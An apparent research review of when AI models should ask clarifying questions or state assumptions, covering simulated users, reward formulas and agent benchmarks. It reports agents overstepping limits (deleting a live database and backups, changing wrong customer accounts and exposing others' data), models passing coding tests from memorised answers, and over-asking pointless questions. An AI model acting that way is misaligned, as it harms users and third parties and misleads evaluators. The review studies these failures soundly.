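Berant and colleagues' simulated user had to submit "2001" even though the assistant had openly assumed the wrong Harry Potter. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, the simulated user can object, and the conversation then continues for up to ten turns until the answer fits what the user wants. The study compares prompts and doesn't train a model, but a builder could train on the same kind of episode.

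### A simulated user who can object

The simulated user works from a list of preferences that is just long enough to single out one reading. In one of the study's examples, a request mentions performance and seniority. Seniority could mean age, rank or joining date, so the list specifies which one the user means, where the cut-off lies and how to measure performance. The user accepts any reasonable assumption about anything that isn't on the list.

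The table shows an invented case, in which the user takes "senior" to mean over 50.

| The model | The user replies | The scorer records |
|---|---|---|
| answers on the basis of job titles | that seniority means age | a wrong assumption |
| asks what "senior" means | that it means age | nothing |
| asks later whether age is really what counts | that it means age | a repeated question |
| asks how to format the result | "Please proceed with your best judgment" | an irrelevant question |

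The researchers call the three kinds of recorded mistake *dissatisfaction signals* and count each kind over the whole conversation. Irrelevant questions count for less at the start, when the model still knows little. If a request has *I* readings and the user has *n* preferences, of which the model has got *r* right or heard from the user, an irrelevant question counts as

1 / *I*^(1 − *r*/*n*).

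With four readings and two preferences, that is 1/4 at first, 1/2 once one preference is known, and 1 once both are. A conversation with none of the three mistakes counts as *clean*. The signals are stand-ins for annoyance, since the researchers didn't ask real users how much each mistake bothers them.

Restricting the user to a list also makes the results easier to reproduce. When the small model Phi-4 played an ordinary simulated user, with the same preferences but freer instructions, GPT-5.4's accuracy averaged 45.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.5 points between runs. With the restricted user, it averaged 62.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The ordinary user also accepted more answers that violated its own preferences.

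### How the strategy decides between asking and assuming

The study's own strategy, *DisPO*, is a set of eight instructions in the prompt. To write them, the researchers collected 600 conversations with GPT-5.4. In half, the model had no guidance on ambiguity, and in the other half it was told to clarify everything and assume nothing. An automated coding assistant reviewed the conversations and their dissatisfaction signals, looked for recurring mistakes and revised the prompt to prevent them. The researchers then repeated this with the conversations in reverse order and kept only the instructions that appeared both times.

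Under these instructions, the model should assume whatever the request implies or a clear convention settles, and ask only if the choice would meaningfully change the outcome. But if a well-known reading competes with a less common one, it should ask rather than silently choose the well-known one. It should ask all its questions in one turn, treat the replies as final, and use its own judgment for any finer distinctions.

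The rule about finer distinctions addresses a habit of the model that had to clarify everything. When one user explained that a "why" question was about capability, not motivation, the model divided capability into ever narrower variants and asked about those.

### The comparison on AmbigQA and Ambrosia

The researchers gave each reading of a question its own conversation, which turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations and 1,141 Ambrosia questions into 2,689. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. Accuracy is the share of final answers that were correct, a turn is one reply by the model, and the three mistake columns are averages per conversation.

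| Dataset and prompt | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, no guidance | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| AmbigQA, DisPO | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |
| AmbigQA, clarify everything | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Ambrosia, no guidance | 66.2% | 1.84 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 36.0% |
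| Ambrosia, DisPO | 68.7% | 2.00 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 44.8% |
| Ambrosia, clarify everything | 61.7% | 3.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.64 | 17.4% |

Clarifying everything removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions on AmbigQA, but conversations grew by 2.3 turns to avoid 0.53 wrong assumptions. That is 4.3 extra turns for each one avoided, even after subtracting the turns that corrections would have taken. On Ambrosia, it was 2.7 extra turns. Correcting a wrong assumption usually takes one turn, so clarifying everything makes sense only if a wrong first answer does damage that a correction can't repair.

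Accuracy also fell, by 3.7 points on AmbigQA and 4.5 on Ambrosia. These drops look real, since accuracy varied by only about 0.9 points across five runs of DisPO, although the researchers describe it as largely stable across strategies. The long conversations may have caused the drops, perhaps because some reached the ten-turn limit without a usable answer. On nvBench 2.0, a third dataset in which users ask for charts, the same instructions added only about half a turn, and accuracy didn't fall.

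DisPO's gains are smaller. It cut wrong assumptions by 16% on AmbigQA and 24% on Ambrosia, and added about 0.2 turns. The share of clean conversations rose by 7.7 and 8.7 percentage points, well above the variation of about 2.8 points between runs. The 1.2-point rise in accuracy on AmbigQA could be due to chance.

The researchers call DisPO's balance *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well on all three signals and better on one. They tested five strategies, including two that decide case by case whether to ask, and four of the five meet this standard on each dataset, so it is a low bar here. On AmbigQA, DisPO made 0.13 fewer wrong assumptions per conversation than the model without guidance, but 0.12 more mistakes of the other two kinds, so its advantage depends on how much worse a wrong assumption is than a pointless question.

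The clean rate also favours asking, because a wrong assumption always makes a conversation unclean but a relevant question doesn't count as a mistake. The question still takes up a turn, even for users whose reading the model would have guessed.

The test's design nearly determines the score of a model that answers immediately. One answer can normally fit only one reading, so on AmbigQA such a model can satisfy at most about 1,142 of the 3,649 simulated users, or 31%. GPT-5.4 without guidance had 31.8% clean conversations. On Ambrosia the limit is about 42%, and GPT-5.4 reached 36.0%. Its 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation therefore come mostly from counting every reading equally.

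For the same reason, DisPO's rule against defaulting to the prominent reading suits a test in which Boston, Georgia, comes up as often as Boston, Massachusetts, but it may not suit ordinary use. The test also contains no clear requests, and the DisPO prompt tells the model that every request is ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the model would ask unnecessary questions. The researchers also have no separate category for covering answers, and treat a response with several answers as a series of separate assumptions.

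### What a continuing episode can teach

If the episode continues after a wrong answer, the model can still earn most of the reward, so reinforcement learning can teach it to make assumptions when needing a correction lowers the reward by a small enough amount. This alone doesn't teach the model to state its assumptions.

For that, users must be more likely to object when they can see the assumption. Write *p* for the chance that the assumption is right, *d* for the chance that a user objects to a wrong one, and *r* for the correction cost. The average reward is

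*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × (1 − *r*).

In the Georgia example, with *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, stating the assumption scores 0.89 and staying silent scores 0.70 if users object to 90% of stated wrong assumptions and 30% of unstated ones. That difference would easily outweigh a length penalty on a few extra words. If users object equally often in both cases, stating the assumption scores no higher, and any length penalty trains the model to leave it out.

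The simulated user in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* must object to every violated preference, whether or not the model has stated an assumption. The AmbigQA prompt tells the model to mention its assumptions. Its sample answer to a question about the current head of the African Union Commission starts by giving the date of the model's latest information. The Ambrosia prompt, however, forbids explanations. The simulated user corrects wrong answers in both cases, so the study can't show how much stating an assumption helps.

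A builder could give the model a reason to state its assumption by letting the simulated user react only to what a real user could see. Someone who wants a company's figure for 2019 and gets a number for 2018 has no reason to object unless the answer includes the year. Berant and colleagues already give their simulated user the intended reading without the correct answer. A builder could extend this setup by letting that user object when the response reveals a different reading.

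### People check less after answering questions

A November 2026 experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that a user who always objects is also unrealistic. Its 180 participants made everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York, with an assistant's help. Half got a response straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Each participant saw one correct response and two that broke a requirement in the instructions.

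In one scenario, the participant needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves. If they do, the faulty response recommends a lock they can install but that takes two weeks to arrive, which misses the deadline.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
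| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the participant named the mistake | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for naming the mistake. Acceptance rose by similar amounts for correct and faulty responses, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, not worse at telling good ones from bad. Part of the increase is a real benefit. Participants asked for changes as a matter of taste in 11% of cases with questions, compared with 19% without them, when the response followed preferences chosen at random.

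But the questions also affected where people looked. Among participants who answered them, 60% accepted a response whose mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, such as the lock's installation, while 43% accepted one whose mistake was elsewhere. They also named the mistake less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23%) than when it was elsewhere (37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled. People may instead skim a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

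This weakens the case for treating a question as the safe choice whenever a model is unsure. A question makes the model less likely to misunderstand a preference, but it also makes the user less likely to catch other mistakes. The training rewards in the earlier sections miss this second effect because they depend on the model's answer and the length of the exchange, not on what the user does with the answer. The effect matters less when the assistant is more reliable. Two thirds of the responses in the experiment were faulty, but if an assistant were nearly always right, most of the additional answers that users accepted would be correct.

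The experiment doesn't show that stating an assumption is safer. No participant saw a stated assumption, and the planted mistakes broke explicit requirements, whereas a wrong assumption fills a gap in the request. A statement like "assuming you'll install it yourself" might direct people to what they need to check, or it might reassure them as a question does. Zheng and colleagues propose marking which parts of a recommendation rest on assumptions, but they warn that only labelling a topic as covered could make people check it even less.

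Like Skantze's findings on spoken conversations, the results suggest that a simulated user should let some mistakes pass. Even when participants later said they had noticed a mistake, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. However, people may find a wrong assumption about their own wishes easier to spot than a missed deadline.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's published guidance for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), lists misunderstanding the task among the main risks, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". If the model can't tell whether a message is a follow-up or a change of subject, it should by default lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies,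 taking into account cues such as the time between messages.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI lists faithfulness to human intent among five core values and wants models to use judgment when instructions don't cover a case. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version asks the model to cover the possible readings of an ambiguous question when it can, and to seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

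In that summary, the model covers the plausible readings before it asks the user a question. IntentRL's recall reward encourages this, while rewarding only an exact match with one hidden intent discourages it.

A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the revised document is also relevant to silent assumptions. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that substitutes the model's judgment for the person's. It also says the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The passage is about second thoughts, such as regretting an angry email, rather than ambiguous wording. Still, a direct answer to an ambiguous request also treats a prediction about the user as settled, and stating the assumption at least gives the user a chance to disagree.

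## Agent tasks where a missing detail may or may not change the result

An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a booking system. As with the request to cancel the flights and hotels in Paris, an agent often can't act on every reading of an instruction, and it may be unable to undo a wrong action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database and its backups while working on the test system. The instruction hadn't limited the agent to the test system.

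But an agent can also look for a missing detail in files and databases before asking anyone, so a builder can't tell from the wording of a request whether the missing detail calls for a question. One way to find out is to remove a detail and watch what agents do.

### Three outcomes of removing a detail

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of unclear request. A request with *semantic ambiguity* has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different but complete answer, as in AmbigQA. An *underspecified* request lacks information needed to carry it out correctly.

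LHAW covers only the second kind. A language model takes complete tasks from three agent benchmarks, picks out details about the goal, constraints, inputs or background, and deletes one or two of them. Agents attempt each altered task several times, typically three, and the original task's checks score the results. The pattern of results determines the class:

- *Outcome-critical:* every attempt fails. One task asks for spreadsheet headers in a particular sky blue. Without the colour, an agent might pick another shade every time.
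- *Divergent:* at least one attempt succeeds, but the attempts don't all pass the same checks. Another task calculates pay from April's attendance file. If the request doesn't name the file and the folder also holds May's, an agent might pick the right one only sometimes.
- *Benign:* every attempt succeeds. In one variant, a request for a job description no longer mentions that the job is for a new graduate software engineer, and the agents still wrote the right one.

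The first two examples use LHAW tasks with invented outcomes, while the third is a variant that Pu and colleagues classed as benign.

A benign detail needs neither a hidden intent nor several readings. There is nothing to ask, so a builder should treat the request as clear and penalize questions about the detail. An outcome-critical detail supports a hidden intent if the user really wanted the original value. A divergent detail supports several readings if the user would accept the different results. If the user would accept only one, as with the payroll, the detail needs a hidden intent instead, and the builder has to deal with attempts that succeed by luck.

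The classes alone don't show whether the user would accept a different result, because the checks compare every result with the original task. The spreadsheet's owner, for example, may be happy with any blue. If the ages are removed from a request for all users aged 18 to 34, agents return every user, which fails the original checks but correctly answers the new request. Pu and colleagues remove this version of the problem by having a language model find such cases and label them *new tasks*. But the model applies the label only when all attempts reach the same answer, so three attempts with three different blues would probably still count as outcome-critical.

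An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the missing detail. An agent that completes a task half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three attempts in a row. The problem is worst in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm and one of the three source benchmarks, where models given complete instructions solved only 45% to 63% of the original tasks behind the outcome-critical variants. A builder should run the original task as many times as the variant and compare the two success rates.

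### What asking adds in each class

Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, who had the complete request and was told to reveal only information in it. The table shows averages across five models from late 2025 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that need several online tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Class | Complete request | Detail removed, no questions | Detail removed, questions allowed |
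|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical (50 tasks) | 95% | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (30) | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign (20) | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Letting agents ask about the missing detail added 52 points where the detail was critical to the outcome, 7 where results diverged, and none where agents could manage without it, as the value-of-information formula predicts. Some of this difference comes from sorting tasks by whether agents failed them, but that can't explain why the same models solved so many more of the outcome-critical tasks once they could ask.

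Asking more questions didn't always help. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions, but each model solved 32 more of the 100 tasks than it did without questions. The prompt told both models that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, so the 97% and 73% rates don't show how often they would ask without such a strong hint.

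Sonnet 4.5 also asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the prompt described the user as a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Describing the user in words may work better than setting numerical penalties, which the prompted Gemma model in Berant and colleagues' study didn't respond to sensibly, but the difference may also be because Sonnet is a much stronger model.

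A reward for agents should distinguish between finding a detail and asking for it. *π-Bench* (2026) simulates users who work with the same assistant over 20 sessions, and gives the same credit whether the agent infers an unstated wish or asks about it. This is reasonable if the agent can't find the answer elsewhere. But if last week's report already shows the user's preferred format, equal credit gives the agent no reason to open the report before asking.

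### Ambiguous details and missing ones

LHAW deletes details, so it can't compare a missing detail with an ambiguous one. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 48 tasks, each in seven versions. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for "a suitable summary" when the goal is ambiguous. When the goal is missing, the request names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

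They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the programs that manage an agent's context and tool calls, with three runs of every combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds if the agent completes the original task and respects all its constraints, including any the altered request omits.

| Version | Completed | Respected constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
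| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Missing details lowered success more than ambiguous ones did in all three categories, probably because the right reading is still one of the possible meanings of ambiguous wording, so an agent can guess it.

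The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked a question during a run, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, so agents must have asked questions in at least 24% of those runs. By this estimate, clarification would make a missing goal less harmful than an ambiguous one. A simple explanation may be that agents ask about obvious gaps but follow their own reading of an ambiguous phrase.

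A missing constraint is the most dangerous case, since nothing in the request hints at it. Agents finished the work as often as they did with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rule in 95% of runs. Their questions would hardly have helped, because few would have led them to the rule.

All these scores treat the original task as a hidden intent, which is fairer in some versions than in others. Someone who asks for "a suitable summary" might welcome several kinds of summary, but only a line count passes. The 25% success rate therefore understates how often such a user would be satisfied. Opening confidential files, however, does harm even if the user forgot to forbid it. It makes sense to enforce that ban in every version, but an agent can learn it only from a standing instruction or a general habit of caution.

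The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete tasks but came fourth and fifth of five on the altered ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the altered tasks, but it succeeded in all three runs in only 11.0% of cases and at least once in 39.9%. Lucky guesses probably explain some of that gap, and a builder who trained only on the successful runs would again be training on those guesses.

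How often agents asked also depended on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of the altered runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A model trained to ask in one harness may therefore ask less in another.

### When an agent may act

In the Georgia example, a wrong assumption did little harm as long as the user could correct it. Agents seem to pay little attention to whether a mistake can be corrected. Ji and colleagues gave five combinations of model and harness 2,208 instructions for routine work on software systems, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems and could not be undone.

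Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a condition for acting. A request rests on certain claims. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", for example, rests on the claim that only one reservation fits that name. The agent may act only if each claim meets at least one of three requirements:

- *Settled:* the agent has seen that the claim holds. If *σ* is the set of situations consistent with everything it has observed, and *φ* is the set in which the claim is true, this means *σ* ⊆ *φ*. A search that lists every match and returns one reservation settles the claim.
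- *Resolved:* the agent has asked, and the user has said which reservation to cancel or has approved the action as it stands.
- *Disclosed:* the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

The second requirement is a clarifying question, and the third is a stated assumption with a deadline.

Unlike the value-of-information formula, this condition ignores probabilities. If a search can return only its first match, the agent has to ask every time, even if duplicate names are very rare. That seems right when the agent might cancel a stranger's flight, but excessive when it is renaming a draft. A builder could impose the condition only on actions that could do serious and irreversible harm, and use penalties for questions and mistakes for the rest.

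Making an action reversible doesn't by itself lead agents to disclose their doubts. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents a tool for undoing the action, some that had previously held back acted. Of the 12 that acted when the search reported a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. An episode that rewards acting should also check whether the agent told the user in time.

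### A second matching record

Whether an agent acts depends as much on what it can see as on what it has learned. Zhao and colleagues tested 36 older agents on 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva, each with two matching records. The agents acted in 20% of runs when the search listed both records, and in 54% when it showed one record and a count of two. When it showed only the first record, they acted in 79%, about as often as when only one record existed.

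Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search showed only the first record, but never acted when it listed or counted the second.

In that last case, no training could make an agent ask specifically when a second record exists. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything the agent can read is the same whether there is one matching record or two, it is equally likely to act before its first question either way. A reward can only make it ask more or less often overall. A builder who wants the agent to learn when to ask has to include some sign of the second record in the tools' output.

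Zhao and colleagues also tested this on tau-bench, a benchmark where agents handle requests from a shop's customers. No two customers in its original tasks share both a name and a postcode. The researchers added a second customer who matched the first on both, then ran 13 older agents on 87 tasks. The table shows the results when the simulated user could give their street if asked.

| What the customer search does | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
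|---|---|---|---|
| Original search, no second customer | | | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match, which is the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns both customers | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Requires the street and returns only the matching account | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

The third row averages over both orders of the two customers. Averaged the same way, the original search has 12.9% wrong accounts and 38.4% completed tasks, so listing both customers helped on both measures. But agents often read both profiles to work out which customer they were talking to and then repeated the other person's details. Requiring the street avoided this without reducing completed tasks. The two zeros for this search follow from its design, since it never returns the wrong account to a user who gives the right street.

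Two of the newest models also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five when the search returned only the wrong customer.

This is a clear case for a hidden intent. Exactly one account is right, the agent can't serve both customers to be safe, and a mistake harms someone outside the conversation. But the simulated user needs to know a detail that distinguishes the accounts. Two thirds of the original tasks gave the user only a name and a postcode, which matched both accounts. When the two newest models questioned the account and then made a change anyway, 10 of their 14 changes followed an answer that couldn't identify the right customer, and none followed an answer that could.

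### Hidden tests that enforce one reading

Coding tasks often have a hidden intent that the agent can't ask about. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the agent receives a bug report from an open-source project and has to change the code. The change must then pass hidden tests from the project's own fix.

When such a task is used for training, nobody answers the agent's clarifying questions or reads its stated assumptions, so neither earns any reward. The agent can submit only one version of the code, so it has to guess. If several designs would fix the bug but the tests accept only one, training teaches the model to guess what the project's developers chose, as with the record-label question for which only one owner counted as correct. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, make the related point that a lucky guess scores the same as asking to be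 certain.

OpenAI has checked how often such tests reject valid solutions. In August 2024, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each one. At least one reviewer found a serious problem of the following kinds:

- In 38.3% of the tasks, the description was underspecified.
- In 61.1%, the tests might reject valid solutions.

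OpenAI's review excluded 68.3% of the tasks, including those with other faults. One excluded task required a warning worded exactly as the developers had agreed in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI said the filter was probably too strict, since one reviewer's objection was enough to exclude a task. It released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports that even these tasks had flaws. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them. Because OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it means that at least 16% of all 500 tasks were flawed. Most of the flawed tasks had one of two kinds of fault,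 which need different remedies.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too *narrow*: they required a particular implementation. For one bug, they required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. The person who reported the bug wouldn't care what the function is called, so the request has several valid solutions, and the tests should accept all of them. Letting the agent ask for the name would only train it to ask a pointless question.

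In 18.8%, the tests were too *wide*, meaning they checked for features the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three. Here the developers did want something more, so the builder should add it to the description, stop testing for it, or give the agent someone to ask.

Models can also pass such tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Rewarding this would train the model to rely on its memory of a project's history, which would not help with a new user's private code.

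OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, with overly strict tests and underspecified prompts among the main causes.

These audits concern evaluations, so they don't prove that coding rewards have taught models to guess. Some of the LHAW results fit that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its attempts on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 50% to 0%. But the lower rates may also be explained by the tasks themselves, since fewer of the coding variants were outcome-critical and an agent can often find a missing detail in the surrounding code. GPT-5.2 still asked in 81% of its coding attempts, and the share of tasks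 it solved rose from 69% to 91%.

Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding only completed tasks favours agents that act too readily. In their results, DeepSeek V4 did exactly the right thing in 36.8% of runs, the highest share, but changed the wrong thing or too much in 46.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, did exactly the right thing in 21.4% of runs, made harmful changes in 27.0%, and asked a question in 44.5%. A reward for success alone would rank DeepSeek higher, but Haiku would overtake it if each harmful change carried a penalty of more than about 0.8 times the reward for a success.

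Newer coding benchmarks let the agent question a simulated person. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent can question a simulated client before it writes the software, which then undergoes acceptance tests. Trinh and colleagues hide three to five details in each task, many of which the agent discovers only after it has started work. A simulated coworker reveals a detail only when the agent asks about it specifically. Four models passed 67% to 85% of the coding tasks when given all the details, but only 1% to 9% when they had to decide what to ask.

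Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a hidden detail and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of hidden details it had uncovered. After training, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa.

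This reward works because Trinh and colleagues chose the details carefully. People checked that each detail was necessary and had a single right answer, and a task stayed in the benchmark only if models almost never passed it without asking. The details were outcome-critical, in LHAW's terms. If a builder gave the same 0.3 reward for questions about benign details, the model would learn to ask for things it could have looked up.
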